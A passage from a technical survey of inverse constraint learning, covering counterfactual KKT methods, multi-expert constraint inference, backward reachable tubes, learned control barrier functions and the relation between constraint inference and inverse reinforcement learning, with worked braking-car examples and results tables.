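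In the other experiment, a robot bartender learned 15 parameters from five human demonstrations recorded in virtual reality. The parameters described the bar top, a cabinet, how far the arm could tilt a drink and how close it could come to a customer. The method recovered the full safe and unsafe sets. This is a good practical result, but the proof doesn't cover it because the human demonstrations were only approximately optimal. Chou and colleagues point out that the relation between how suboptimal a path is and how much it violates the KKT conditions is generally unknown.

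### Counterfactuals that earn more reward

Boxes describe many constraints poorly, and the dynamics of a walking robot are hard to write down. In *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, Zhang, Chou and Chiu represent both the constraints and the dynamics with neural networks. Their method is called Counterfactual KKT (CF-KKT), but it goes back to assuming a known reward.

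CF-KKT learns the dynamics from the expert's transitions. It takes 24-step pieces of the demonstrations, perturbs the actions in 64 random ways and uses the learned dynamics to predict where each version would lead. Each version's score includes an estimate of the reward that would follow the last step, so that a version can't outscore the expert by ending in a bad position. CF-KKT treats any version that scores higher than the expert's actions as an example of unsafe behavior, although no robot ever carries it out.

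For the agent with a goal of 3 and a bound at 1, moving from 1 to 1.2 lowers the loss from 2 to 1.62, so the method treats 1.2 as an unsafe example. Moving to 0.8 raises the loss to 2.42, so the method discards 0.8.

Zhang and colleagues prove that this inference is correct if the expert is globally optimal and the learned dynamics and value estimates are exact. If a better-scoring version broke no constraint, the expert could have earned more by following it for 24 steps and then continuing in the best permitted way, which contradicts its optimality. At least one of the steps must therefore be unsafe, but the proof doesn't show which one. The training rule raises the average constraint score over all 24 steps, so it can also mark harmless states on the way to a violation as unsafe.

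On each of five simulated robot tasks, 92% to 100% of the selected versions contained a violation of the true constraints, and 75% to 100% of the individual states were violations. When a constraint limited a robot's position, none of the first states were violations but 83% of the last ones were, because a changed action takes time to move the robot.

CF-KKT relies on the known reward to tell a constraint from a reward. If the agent with a goal of 3 had a penalty of 5 per unit beyond 1 that was missing from the known reward, it would still stop at 1, and CF-KKT would still label 1.2 unsafe. The likelihood measure of evidence for a ban has the same weakness.

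In an ablation, the KKT conditions alone distinguished safe from unsafe states only slightly better than chance. Zhang and colleagues trained one version with only the loss based on these conditions and another with only the counterfactuals. They then measured how often each gave an unsafe state a higher constraint score than a safe one, where guessing would achieve 50%. The KKT-only version averaged 56%, the counterfactual-only version 78% and the full method 75%. However, the counterfactual-only version classified every state in the test data as unsafe. Adding the KKT loss, which uses the expert's states as examples of safety, moved the boundary to a more useful place. For one of the ant robots, 77% of the test transitions were safe. The KKT-only version classified 99% as safe, the counterfactual-only version none and the full method 68%.

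(The KKT loss is also only loosely based on the real conditions. It treats each step separately, although the exact conditions link neighboring steps. When Zhang and colleagues tried to include those links, training broke down on two tasks and the robots earned very little on the others.)

### When the reward or the dynamics are wrong

An appendix to the CF-KKT paper replaces the known reward with a neural network. The table gives the number of violations in 1,000 steps, averaged over ten random seeds. ICSDICE, an earlier method, infers constraints from the expert's data and 200,000 further transitions, some of which may be unsafe.

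| Robot and limit | ICSDICE | CF-KKT, exact reward | CF-KKT, reward network | CF-KKT, network also fitted to slopes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, forward speed | 87.5 | 2.8 | 7.1 | 2.3 |
| Ant, joint speeds | 82.3 | 15.3 | 89.4 | 67.0 |
| Hopper, foot angle | 110.6 | 17.6 | 65.1 | 37.3 |
| Cheetah, position | 83.0 | 54.3 | 133.5 | 51.1 |
| Walker, forward speed | 170.1 | 74.3 | 138.0 | 100.2 |

With the exact reward, CF-KKT had fewer violations than ICSDICE on every task. It learned the constraint from safe data only, but Zhang and colleagues then trained the robots' final policies on the 200,000 further transitions, so the complete procedure used some unsafe data.

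The simpler reward network lost much of the advantage, and on two tasks it did worse than ICSDICE. Stationarity depends on the slope of the reward, and a network can match the reward's values closely while getting its slope wrong. An error of $0.01\sin(100x)$, for example, never exceeds 0.01, but its slope can reach 1. Fitting the network to the true slopes too reduced violations on every task.

This appendix doesn't show that CF-KKT works with an unknown reward. The researchers trained the first network on the true reward values and the second on the true values and slopes. An observer who has only demonstrations has neither, and a reward fitted to those demonstrations could itself explain why the expert avoids the unsafe alternatives. Those alternatives would then no longer score higher than the expert's actions, and the method would have no counterfactuals to learn from.

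Errors in the learned dynamics can distort the recovered constraint as well. Zhang and colleagues analyze this for a simpler method, where the observer knows the constraint's form and only has to find its parameters. They prove that a small change in the weights of the dynamics network changes the recovered parameters roughly in proportion. The proof requires the KKT equations to have a smooth, locally unique solution. It also excludes borderline contacts, such as when an agent's goal is exactly 1. That agent reaches the bound without pressing against it, so a tiny error could change whether the observer counts the agent as touching the bound.

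The result holds only locally, and the constant of proportionality can be large. It also doesn't apply to the neural version, whose counterfactuals depend on what the learned dynamics predict away from the demonstrations, where they are least supported by data.

In tests with one trajectory per robot, the simpler method estimated a position limit of −3.0 as −2.98 for the cheetah but as −2.05 for the ant. Zhang and colleagues link the ant's error to demonstrations that fit the KKT conditions less well. For a quadcopter, the method recovered the squared radius of an obstacle, 64, exactly. For a swimming robot, it estimated 0.048 instead of 0.04.

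### Several experts with unknown preferences

*Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* also tries to infer rewards and constraints from the same demonstrations, but it uses likelihoods instead of gradients. It assumes a known number of groups that share the same forbidden cells but have their own terrain preferences. The algorithm repeatedly estimates which group produced each path, adjusts each group's terrain weights, and adds bans on cells that nobody visited.

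In this model, a preference applies to every cell of a given terrain, but a ban can apply to a single cell, which can let us tell the two apart. If a walker seeks out grass everywhere else but goes around one patch of grass on her best route, a ban on that patch can explain the detour, but no weight for grass can.

The paper's main experiment doesn't use this difference. It had twenty paths on a 6-by-6 grid, ten from an expert who liked grass and ten from one who liked rocks. The forbidden cells were the water cells, and water was also one of the terrain types, so a strong dislike of water in both experts would explain the paths as well as a ban would.

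The algorithm inferred both a constraint banning the water and a negative weight on water for each expert, which the paper counts as correct. But the algorithm adjusts a weight by comparing how often the experts entered the water with how often the model predicts they would. Once all the water is banned, both frequencies are zero whatever the weight is, so the negative weight is left over from an earlier step and the data no longer support it.

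The rule that a ban must make every group's paths more likely is also weak, because almost any unvisited cell satisfies it. As in Scobee and Sastry's method, it is therefore mainly the stopping threshold that limits how many cells are banned. The paper recommends a threshold between 0.01 and 2. For a single group, a ban would meet a threshold of 0.01 if an unconstrained agent would enter the cell on at least 1% of its trips, while a threshold of 2 would require about 86%. On the 6-by-6 grid, the algorithm also banned several harmless cells that neither expert had visited.

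Separating the experts' preferences made little difference to the inferred bans. Across 50 sets of demonstrations from two kinds of expert, a version that allowed for two groups found 95.5% of the forbidden cells, and 86.9% of the bans it inferred were real. For a version that treated everyone as one group, the figures were 93.5% and 85.7%.

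## The learned unsafe region depends on how the system moves

The courier can stop in front of a closed cell, so the cell itself is the only place she has to avoid. A car can't always stop in time. If it drives straight at a wall at 10 m/s and can brake at 5 m/s², it needs $10^2/(2\times 5)=10$ meters to stop. If it is any closer than that, it will hit the wall whatever the driver does. With brakes half as strong, it needs 20 meters.

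A driver who never hits the wall also never enters this last stretch at full speed. An observer of many safe trips will notice that nobody is ever 8 meters from the wall at 10 m/s. The rule behind this could be either "don't hit the wall" or "don't be that close at that speed".

The two rules can give different results when someone drives a different car. Suppose the observer adopts the second rule after watching the car with good brakes. Under that rule, being 15 meters from the wall at 10 m/s is safe, but the car with weak brakes will hit the wall from there at 5 m/s, even if it brakes as hard as it can. If the observer had watched the car with weak brakes instead, the rule would prohibit the same state for the car with good brakes, although that car could stop with 5 meters to spare.

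Qadri and colleagues argue in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* that inverse constraint learning recovers the second kind of rule.

### States from which failure is unavoidable

The failure set contains the states that already violate the constraint, which here means touching the wall. Its backward reachable tube contains every state from which the system can no longer avoid the failure set. The tube includes the failure set and depends on the dynamics. For the better car, it is 10 meters deep at 10 m/s and 2.5 meters deep at 5 m/s. When gusts or other disturbances can push the system, the tube contains every state from which the worst possible disturbance would force a failure.

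(The term has no fixed meaning. *A Simple Approach to Constraint-Aware Imitation Learning with Application to Autonomous Racing* (2025) uses it for the states from which a car can reach a safe target without breaking a constraint, so its tube is the safe region.)

Engineers compute the tube with Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, which treats safety as a game between the controller and the disturbance. Let $\ell(s)$ be a margin that is positive outside the failure set and negative inside it, such as the distance to the wall. The value $V(s,t)$ is the smallest margin the system will have between time $t$ and the end, if the controller does its best and the disturbance does its worst. McPherson, Scobee and colleagues (2018), in *Modeling Supervisor Safe Sets for Improving Collaboration in Human-Robot Teams*, give the equation that defines it:

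$$\min\Big\{\ell(s)-V(s,t),\ \ \frac{\partial V}{\partial t}(s,t)+\max_{a}\min_{d}\,\nabla V(s,t)\cdot f(s,a,d)\Big\}=0,\qquad V(s,T)=\ell(s).$$

Here $f$ gives the system's motion under action $a$ and disturbance $d$. The first term keeps the value from exceeding the current margin. The second term is zero when the worst moment is still to come, because the value then stays constant while the action and disturbance are both optimal. A solver starts from the margins at the final time $T$ and works backward until the values stop changing. The tube is the set of states whose value is negative.

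For the car, the value is the distance left to the wall after the hardest possible braking, with distances past the wall counted as negative. At 15 meters from the wall and 10 m/s, it is $15-10=5$ with good brakes and $15-20=-5$ with weak ones. Most systems have no such formula, so the solver stores values on a grid. With 200 points per dimension, a three-dimensional system needs 8 million values, and a six-dimensional system needs 64 trillion.

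### Two rules that permit the same policies

Lemma 4.1 in Qadri and colleagues' paper states that an expert who must stay out of the failure set has the same optimal policies as one who must stay out of the whole tube. A policy that enters the tube is bound to fail, so a policy that never fails never enters it. A policy that stays out of the tube also never fails, because the tube contains the failure set.

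The two rules permit exactly the same policies, so they lead to the same behavior in every task, whatever the reward. This makes the ambiguity harder to resolve than the one between a ban and a penalty. A large enough reward for entering the courier's cell would reveal a penalty, but no reward would show whether the driver's rule concerns the wall or the zone in front of it. The likelihood method can't separate the two rules either, because both remove the same paths.

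The lemma assumes that a trip lasts long enough for the consequences to occur. If a race ends at a line 5 meters before the wall and the recording stops there, a driver can cross the line at 10 m/s without appearing to break any rule.

Stocking, McPherson and colleagues (2021), in *Discretizing Dynamics for Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference*, had already used this idea to generate demonstrations. Their simulated experts act freely until they reach the edge of the tube, where a safety controller takes over. The paper points out that the controller removes only trajectories that were already infeasible, so the best trajectory stays the same.

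### What one exact round of learning recovers

The lemma shows that the data fit both rules. Theorem 4.2 establishes which rule the learner ends up with in an idealized, entropy-regularized version of Kim and colleagues' game between learners and a constraint.

The game begins with no constraint, so the entropy bonus takes the learner to every state at least occasionally, including the failure set. A classifier then compares the learner's states with the expert's. If $\rho(s)$ is the share of time an agent spends in state $s$, the best classifier assigns the cost

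$$\hat c_1(s)=\ln\frac{\rho_{\text{learner}}(s)}{\rho_{\text{expert}}(s)}$$

up to an added constant. If the learner spends 2% of its time in a state and the expert 1%, the cost is $\ln 2\approx0.69$. In the tube the expert's share is zero, so the cost is infinite. The expert also has an entropy bonus and visits every state outside the tube, so the cost there is finite. The states with infinite cost are therefore exactly the tube, after a single round.

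Most of this depends on the expert visiting every safe state, a demanding assumption even in theory. Even with a high-entropy policy, the expert can't reach a state that no safe path leads to. For example, a courtyard closed off by walls may be safe inside, but the expert never visits it. If the unconstrained learner gets in by going through the walls, the classifier assigns the courtyard infinite cost.

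Finite data have a similar effect. If an expert visits a safe state on one trip in 10,000, about 90% of sets of 1,000 trips will not include that state, and a learner given one of those sets can't distinguish it from a state in the tube.

Human drivers leave much larger gaps in the demonstrations, because they rarely brake as late as they could. Suppose every driver starts braking 30 meters from the wall, for comfort. No demonstration then shows a car 25 meters away at 10 m/s, but an unconstrained learner passes through that state on its way to the wall. The classifier marks as unsafe the states that the learner visits and the drivers don't, which here means everything within 30 meters at that speed. This region matches neither the wall nor the tube.

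Demonstrators may also be wrong about how the system moves. McPherson and colleagues model a person who supervises robots and steps in when one seems about to hit an obstacle. The supervisor judges this from a mental model of the robots and may underestimate how sharply they can turn. The researchers computed value functions for different maximum turning rates and chose the one that best explained where a person had intervened. In a user study, robots that stayed inside the safe set learned this way triggered significantly fewer needless interventions than robots using a standard safety controller ($p=0.03$). Similarly, if a driver believes that good brakes are weak and stays out of a 20-meter zone, an observer will learn the tube for a car with weaker brakes.

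Demonstrations of several tasks can fill some of the gaps. The proof still holds if the expert's share of time is a sum over many experts with the same dynamics and constraint. None of them enters the tube, so the learned region still contains it. The learned region equals the tube only if the experts together visit every safe state.

### Two cars and a round obstacle

Qadri and colleagues test the result on a simulated car whose state is its position and heading. The car has to reach a goal without touching a circular obstacle of radius 1. It moves forward at 0.6 by default, and the controller can change this speed and turn the car. Disturbances push it by up to 0.6 along each axis.

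The two versions of the car differ only in how much they can change speed and how fast they can turn. The agile car can change its speed by up to 1.5 in either direction and turn at up to 1.5 radians per second. For the less agile car, both limits are 0.7. The agile car can therefore reverse at 0.9, slightly faster than the strongest diagonal push of 0.85. The less agile car can reverse at only 0.1, so if it faces the obstacle, its main escape is to turn away. A quarter turn takes it 2.2 seconds, compared with 1.0 for the agile car.

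For each car, the researchers trained an expert that knew where the obstacle was and collected about 150 demonstrations with different starts and goals. They ran the multi-task game on each set and computed the true tubes separately on a grid of 200 points per dimension. The network's output can't be infinite because it lies between −1 and 1, so they counted a state as unsafe if its score was above 0.6.

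The learned regions resembled the computed tubes, and both were larger for the less agile car, although the two experts avoided the same obstacle. This is the clearest evidence for the theorem, since a method that recovered the failure set would have produced the same region for both cars. The numerical evidence is harder to interpret. Qadri and colleagues report accuracy, precision and recall as support for the match with the tube, but the caption of their chart describes the scores as a comparison with the true failure set. They attribute the errors to states that the experts seldom visited. More tasks would help, but the game requires training a complete policy for each one.

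The experiment also suggests why the problem didn't appear in earlier papers, which mostly used agile systems. The tube of an agile system is almost the same as its failure set. For example, an agent that moves one cell at a time and can always stay put can avoid a collision from any state where one hasn't already happened.

### Where the tube is what you want

Someone who plans to use the same car again may prefer the tube to the failure set. Suppose a new driving policy is learning by trial and error and fails to brake. If the constraint covers only the wall, the penalty comes when the car hits it, whereas a constraint that covers the tube gives the penalty a second earlier, at the 10-meter mark, when the mistake happens. At ten decisions per second, the earlier penalty means the learning algorithm doesn't have to determine which of the last ten decisions caused the crash.

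Qadri and colleagues also expect policy search to need fewer samples, because safe policies are a subset of all policies. But by their own lemma, banning the failure set leaves the same subset. Any advantage over knowing the failure set must come from the earlier warning, and they don't measure how large that advantage is.

Safety filters need the tube more directly. A filter lets an ordinary controller act and changes its commands only when they would lead to trouble. Many filters use a control barrier function $B$, which is positive in a safe region and has to satisfy a condition on its rate of change. At every state there must be an action for which

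$$\dot B+\alpha(B)\ge 0,$$

where $\alpha$ is an increasing function with $\alpha(0)=0$. This lets $B$ fall quickly far from the edge but not at all once it reaches zero. For the car with good brakes, one such function is $B=x-v^2/10$, where $x$ is the distance to the wall and $v$ the speed. With $\alpha(B)=B$, a car at 10 m/s may coast until it is 20 meters away. At 15 meters it has to brake at 2.5 m/s² or more, and at 10 meters it has to brake at the full 5.

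A neural network can learn $B$ from states labeled safe or unsafe, but the labels have to mark the tube. If 8 meters at 10 m/s were labeled safe, no action would satisfy the condition there. In *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning*, Yang and Sibai get their labels from inverse constraint learning and cite Qadri and colleagues' theorem as the reason this should work.

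Their method needs the system's dynamics, safe demonstrations and a "reference controller" that pursues the task without regard for safety. The method follows the steps of the multi-task game, but the learner is the reference controller restricted by the current constraint. The final classifier then labels new simulated trajectories, and a second network learns the barrier function from them.

The table shows how often each filter led to a collision and how often it reached the goal, in percent. "Edge labels" is an earlier method that treats the border of the demonstrated region as unsafe. "True labels" trains on the same kind of data with correct safety labels.

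| System | Edge labels: collisions / successes | Learned labels: collisions / successes | True labels: collisions / successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot that can stop instantly | 0 / 9.8 | 0 / 80.6 | 0 / 86.2 |
| Inverted pendulum | 5.0 / 95.0 | 0.2 / 99.8 | 0.6 / 99.4 |
| Car at constant speed | 69.3 / 6.4 | 1.8 / 97.6 | 0.3 / 99.6 |
| Quadrotor | 75.0 / 0 | 17.1 / 77.2 | 1.5 / 98.0 |

Learned labels were nearly as good as true ones for the pendulum and the car. For the pendulum, they correctly marked most of the states that lead to failure as well as those that already are failures. For the quadrotor, the collision rate was 17% with learned labels and 1.5% with true ones. Part of that gap comes from a shortcut that trains the barrier function only in the last round. Without the shortcut, the collision rate with learned labels fell to 9.3%, still six times the rate with true labels. The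 quadrotor has six state dimensions, and the researchers had only 60 demonstrations of it.

For the robot that can stop instantly, the tube is just the obstacle, and the classifier marked it correctly. But the demonstrations all passed close to the obstacle and didn't cover the open space farther out, so the classifier marked that space as unsafe too, as Yang and Sibai expected.

The cutoff for calling a state unsafe matters too. Yang and Sibai used 0.6 for two of the systems, 0.4 for the car and 0.3 for the pendulum, and report that a poor choice can ruin the filter. With their loss and equal amounts of data, a perfectly trained classifier gives each state the score $(\rho_{\text{learner}}-\rho_{\text{expert}})/(\rho_{\text{learner}}+\rho_{\text{expert}})$. A cutoff of 0.6 marks any state that the simulated policy visits at least four times as often as the expert, and a cutoff of 0.3 marks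 any state it visits at least about twice as often. The theorem's cutoff corresponds to an infinite ratio. They suggest tuning the cutoff on validation data, but doing this by counting collisions requires knowing which states are collisions, and the method is meant for cases where the failure set is hard to specify.

### Moving the region to another system

Yang and Sibai train and test each filter on the same system, but researchers often want constraints they can transfer to a different one. Papadimitriou and Li, for instance, say one reason to infer constraints is that a policy learned under one set of dynamics may not suit an agent with another. Liu and colleagues argue for transfer using the example of a single forbidden state, which stays off limits whatever the dynamics are. This holds for a failure set but not for a learned tube, which depends on the dynamics of the original system.

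How much harm this does depends on how the new system uses the region. If the weaker car uses the zone learned from the car with good brakes as an alarm that triggers full braking at the edge, it starts braking at 10 meters and hits the wall at 7 m/s. The same zone does no harm in a planner that looks ahead, because the planner has to find a whole trip that never enters the zone. The weaker car can do that only by starting to brake at 20 meters, so the planner makes it brake there.

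Qadri and colleagues first wrote that a region learned from an agile car would probably lead a less agile one into violations while it trained. In a later version of the paper, they removed this warning and compared finished policies instead. A tube contains its failure set, so a finished policy that stays out of the learned region also stays out of the failure set, whatever the new dynamics are. This holds only if the learned region is accurate, which is hard to achieve in states that the old system could never reach. For example, demonstrations from a car with a top speed of 10 m/s provide little information about which states are unsafe at 20 m/s.

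A plan for the less agile system doesn't lose any performance either, as long as the more agile system can do everything the less agile one can. Suppose the weaker car has a plan that keeps it safe forever. The better car could also stay safe from every state along that plan, by braking just as gently. The plan therefore never enters the better car's tube, so the learned region doesn't rule it out.

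Transfer in the other direction makes the zone too restrictive. The zone learned from weak brakes limits the better car to 7 m/s at 10 meters from the wall, although that car could stop from 10 m/s. If the car is already going 10 m/s at 15 meters, the planner finds no permitted plan, even though the car is in no danger.

These results fit with Yue and colleagues' finding that transferring a constraint protects safety in new environments, while transferring a reward correction may not. An exact tube, used as a constraint on whole plans, is safe to transfer, but it can be much too strict.

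### Getting back to the failure set

No task can distinguish the wall from the zone under fixed dynamics, so the observer needs different dynamics or further assumptions. Qadri and colleagues suggest collecting demonstrations from systems that move differently, learning a region from each, and keeping only the states that all the regions share. Those states would include the failure set, because every tube contains it.

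With the two cars, this leaves the 10-meter zone, which lies inside the larger one, so the weaker car doesn't help narrow it. To shrink the zone to 5 meters, the observer would need a car that brakes at 10 m/s². Systems with different strengths, such as one car that brakes well and another that steers well, are more useful because each can escape from states that trap the other.

Missing part of the failure set is a bigger problem for this proposal than for a single region, because the intersection leaves out anything that any one of the learned regions leaves out. If ten regions each miss an independent random 2% of the failure set, the intersection misses about 18%. A state that one expert avoids only out of habit causes less trouble, since another expert may visit it, which removes it from the intersection.

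Slow driving provides some of the same information without a second car. At 1 m/s, the better car's zone is 10 centimeters deep and the weaker car's is 20. If the observer assumes the rule depends only on position, drivers who creep up to the wall and stop will show almost exactly where it is. This doesn't work for a system that can't slow down, such as an airplane.

An observer who knows the dynamics can also test possible failure sets directly. Stocking and colleagues do this for a simulated pendulum. They divide its angles and speeds into 100 cells, exactly one of which the experts must avoid, and rank the cells by Scobee and Sastry's method. After nine demonstrations, the forbidden cell was among the five most likely. Knowing the dynamics helps because a path through any state in the tube will eventually enter the forbidden cell. A ban on that cell therefore explains at least as much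 avoidance as a ban on any other single cell in its tube. A ban on the whole tube would explain exactly as much, but Stocking and colleagues consider only single cells.

Optimality conditions can use the dynamics in a similar way. *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* starts from exact conditions in which the dynamics have their own multipliers, which link each moment to the next. Suppose a driver brakes as late as possible and comes to rest against the wall. The wall's multiplier is positive only at the end, and the multipliers on the dynamics carry its effect back to when braking began, two seconds earlier. An observer who assumes a limit on position can then place the wall where the car stopped. A limit on the combination of distance and speed would also fit the trip, since the car follows that limit from the start of braking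 until it stops.

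## Does constraint inference reduce to ordinary inverse reinforcement learning?

Learning a constraint usually takes three nested searches. Kim and colleagues' algorithm picks a candidate cost, adjusts a multiplier until the cost limit holds, and trains a policy for each value of the multiplier. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning needs only two searches, one for the reward and one for the policy. In 2024, Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth argued in *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the search for the multiplier is unnecessary and that ordinary inverse reinforcement learning works as well or better. Yue and colleagues replied in 2025 that the simpler method learns faster but can lead to unsafe behavior in a new environment.

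### Absorbing the multiplier

For a single task with known reward $r$, Kim and colleagues' game is

$$\max_{c\in\mathcal C}\ \max_{\lambda>0}\ \min_{\pi}\ \big[J(\pi_E,\,r-\lambda c)-J(\pi,\,r-\lambda c)\big],$$

where $\mathcal C$ is the class of candidate costs and $J(\pi,f)$ is the total of $f$ that policy $\pi$ expects over an episode. Write $G(h)$ for the inner minimum when the learner faces a penalty $h$. The learner can always copy the expert, so $G(h)$ is never positive, and it equals zero exactly when no policy beats the expert under the reward $r-h$. The game therefore looks for a penalty that makes the expert optimal. That is inverse reinforcement learning with part of the reward known in advance.

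The cost and the multiplier enter the game only through their product. Suppose $\mathcal C$ contains every positive multiple of each of its members. Then

$$\max_{c\in\mathcal C}\max_{\lambda>0} G(\lambda c)=\max_{c\in\mathcal C}G(c).$$

The left side is at least as large as the right because $\lambda$ can be 1. It can't be larger, because for any $c$ and $\lambda$ on the left, $\lambda c$ is also in $\mathcal C$, and choosing it on the right gives the same value. This is the first part of Hugessen and colleagues' Theorem 4.1.

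For the agent that may take $a_2$ at most three quarters of the time, ordinary inverse reinforcement learning recovers the cap's Lagrange multiplier as a reward penalty. The agent's rewards are 0 and 2, and its entropy weight is 1. Let the only candidate cost be a penalty of $w$ each time it takes $a_2$. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning raises $w$ while the learner takes $a_2$ more often than the expert and lowers it when the learner takes $a_2$ less often. At $w=0$ the learner takes $a_2$ 88% of the time and the expert 75%, so $w$ goes up. At $w=1$ the learner takes it 73% of the time, so $w$ comes down. It settles at 0.90, which is the multiplier. An algorithm with a separate multiplier $\lambda$ would take the same steps, since it raises $\lambda$ while the learner's cost exceeds the expert's.

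The second part of the theorem assumes that rewards and costs can be any weighted sums of some fixed features, with positive or negative weights. Any solution of the ordinary inverse problem then also solves the constraint problem. But this assumption also makes the known reward irrelevant. If $r$ is one of these sums, $r-c$ can be any of them, so the observer has to infer a reward from behavior alone. For instance, setting $c=r$ always solves the game, because the corrected reward is then zero and every policy is optimal.

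(The proof also treats the features' averages as if they could vary independently, which they generally can't. If every policy is available, the set it needs is convex anyway, because the set of occupancy measures is.)

The practical algorithm is more restrictive. It pushes costs to be nonnegative, so a correction can only discourage behavior, and it penalizes costs on the expert's states, which steers the solution away from $c=r$. It also trains the learner with an entropy bonus, so with zero reward the learner would act at random rather than be free to copy the expert.

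### Which costs qualify

The condition is easy to check for the costs that researchers use.

| Class of costs | Contains every positive multiple of its members? |
|---|---|
| Any nonnegative function of state and action | Yes |
| Nonnegative weighted sums of fixed features | Yes |
| Neural network with a linear or leaky-ReLU output | Yes |
| Neural network with an output between 0 and 1 | No |
| Walls that are either present or absent | No |
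| Network output clipped to between 0 and 20 | No |

(A leaky ReLU passes positive numbers through unchanged and shrinks negative ones. Multiplying the weights of the last layer therefore multiplies the output.)

The fourth row describes the network that Anwar and colleagues introduced. Without a multiplier, its scores could supply the charge of 0.90 that the capped agent needs when $a_2$ is worth 2, but not the 3.90 it needs when $a_2$ is worth 5.

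Hugessen and colleagues describe a qualifying class as a "convex cone", but the first part of their proof uses only scaling, not convexity. A blog post about the method, *Lane-Following with Simple ICRL*, states this weaker condition. A class of penalties on single cells therefore qualifies, even though a mixture of two such penalties isn't in the class.

An observer with a bounded class can also add all the multiples of its members. The original game already searches that larger set, because it multiplies every candidate by every positive $\lambda$. But the observer then loses the guarantee of Kim and colleagues' bound on the learner's violations. That bound requires a bounded class of costs, since with unbounded costs a single bad round can worsen the average without limit. Hugessen and colleagues accept this loss and argue that large neural networks often don't meet the bound's conditions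 anyway.

### Why several tasks are different

In the multi-task game, the tasks share one cost $c$, but each has its own multiplier $\lambda^k$. Absorbing the multipliers into the cost gives each task a separate correction $\lambda^k c$. An observer who learned these corrections independently would lose the pooled evidence that removed the false walls from the ant's maze. Using one correction for all the tasks keeps the evidence pooled but forces the multipliers to be equal.

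Suppose the capped agent has a second task in which $a_2$ is worth 5. The cap is the same, so the expert takes $a_2$ 75% of the time in both tasks, which requires a penalty of 0.90 in the first and 3.90 in the second. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning on the pooled data fits a single penalty of about 1.84, which makes the overall frequency 75%. But the learner then takes $a_2$ 54% of the time in the first task, which is far too cautious, and 96% in the second, which is 21 percentage points over the cap. More demonstrations of these tasks would give the same penalty.

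*Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* proves that a suitable shared penalty may not exist. We can still describe the multi-task game as inverse reinforcement learning with one correction per task if we also require all the corrections to be multiples of each other.

A hard ban is easier to represent as a single penalty if the experts are perfect optimizers. A penalty above 40 on the courier's closed cell explains both her first detour and the one that adds 40 steps. This may be why Kim and colleagues could weight all the maze data equally without much harm.

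### Tests on the training task

Hugessen and colleagues tested the single-task version on five simulated robots from Liu, Luo and colleagues' benchmark: an ant, a half-cheetah, a walker, a swimmer and an inverted pendulum. Most of the constraints keep the robot out of part of the $x$ axis. They measured the reward each robot earned before its first violation and the share of episodes with at least one violation.

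Their plain version, IRL-Base, adds a learned cost to maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, clips that cost to between 0 and 20, and rescales the rewards. The full version, IRL-Plus, makes three changes:

- A leaky-ReLU output and a penalty on the squared cost of the expert's states replace the clipping. The cost of states the expert avoids can then grow freely.
- Separate networks estimate the long-run reward and the long-run cost. The reward stays fixed during training but the cost keeps changing, so one network for both would have to keep relearning the part that hasn't changed.
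- Training periodically resets the last layer of a network, because networks that have fitted early data can become slow to adapt. Without this, the robot might stay attached to what it learned before the cost had taken shape.

One baseline, MECL, is a version of Anwar and colleagues' method and trains its policy with an explicit multiplier. The other, GACL, adapts an adversarial imitation method and has no multiplier. Each method ran with five random seeds. The paper pools results across the robots and reports four summary statistics (mean, median, interquartile mean and shortfall from the expert) with 95% confidence intervals.

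| Comparison | Reward before first violation | Share of episodes with a violation |
|---|---|---|
| IRL-Base with MECL | Mostly higher, not always significantly | Significantly lower on three of four statistics |
| IRL-Plus with MECL | Significantly higher on all four | Significantly lower on three of four |
| IRL-Base with GACL | No significant difference | Generally lower |
| IRL-Plus with GACL | Significantly higher on all but the median | Significantly lower on all but the median |
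| IRL-Plus with IRL-Base | Significantly higher on all but the median | Slightly higher, not significantly |

Most of the improvement from IRL-Base to IRL-Plus came from replacing the clipping. Separate networks and resets did not help individually but helped slightly together.

The results for individual robots are less clear. On three of the five robots, at least one of the new method's five variants earned significantly more reward than MECL at a similar violation rate. On the other two, the confidence intervals overlapped. Choosing the best of five variants after seeing the results also biases the comparison toward the new method.

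Earlier work had found that an explicit multiplier works better when some demonstrations are bad. Hugessen and colleagues tested this on the half-cheetah, with data in which 20%, 50% or 80% of the expert's trajectories broke the constraint. GACL got no reward before its first violation. IRL-Plus and MECL both had almost no violations, and IRL-Plus got more reward, although the difference was significant only when 20% of the trajectories broke the constraint.

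The comparison with MECL doesn't isolate the effect of the multiplier, because the new method trains its policies with soft actor-critic (SAC) while MECL uses proximal policy optimization (PPO). When Hugessen and colleagues rebuilt MECL on SAC, none of the six settings they tried worked consistently. Kim and colleagues did get a similar method to work with SAC, but they added other techniques, such as periodically imitating the expert directly. Hugessen and colleagues acknowledge the difference and don't claim that ordinary inverse reinforcement learning is better in every case. Their experiments do show that a method without a multiplier can be competitive, which matters more for their argument.

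Every test used the reward and dynamics that the robots had trained on. The experiments therefore say nothing about whether the learned cost transfers.

*Lane-Following with Simple ICRL* applies the method to a small simulated car. The known reward is for speed, and the expert stays in the right-hand lane. On the larger of two loops, adding a learned cost nearly doubled the time in the correct lane compared with rewarding speed alone, but the car still left the lane. Cars that learned their whole reward from the expert, or had a hand-designed one, kept to the lane better but hardly moved. The researchers also transferred the policy from the best seed to a real robot, without training a new policy under the learned cost, and the robot made a few successful turns on a matching track.

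### How much data each method needs

In the simpler approach, which Yue and colleagues call inverse reward correction, the learner looks for any function $\Delta r$ that makes the expert optimal under $r+\Delta r$. They compare it with constraint inference in an idealized setting, where the learner can try any action in any state and see the next state and what the expert would have done there. Many corrections and many cost functions fit the same expert's behavior, so they ask how many samples the learner needs to estimate the whole set of explanations to within $\varepsilon$.

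With $S$ states, $A$ actions and rewards up to $R_{\max}$, their upper bounds are

$$n_{\text{correction}}=\tilde O\!\left(\frac{4\gamma^2R_{\max}^2\,SA}{(1-\gamma)^4\,\varepsilon^2}\right),\qquad n_{\text{constraint}}=\tilde O\!\left(\frac{\gamma^2\sigma^2\,SA}{(1-\gamma)^6\,\varepsilon^2}\right),$$

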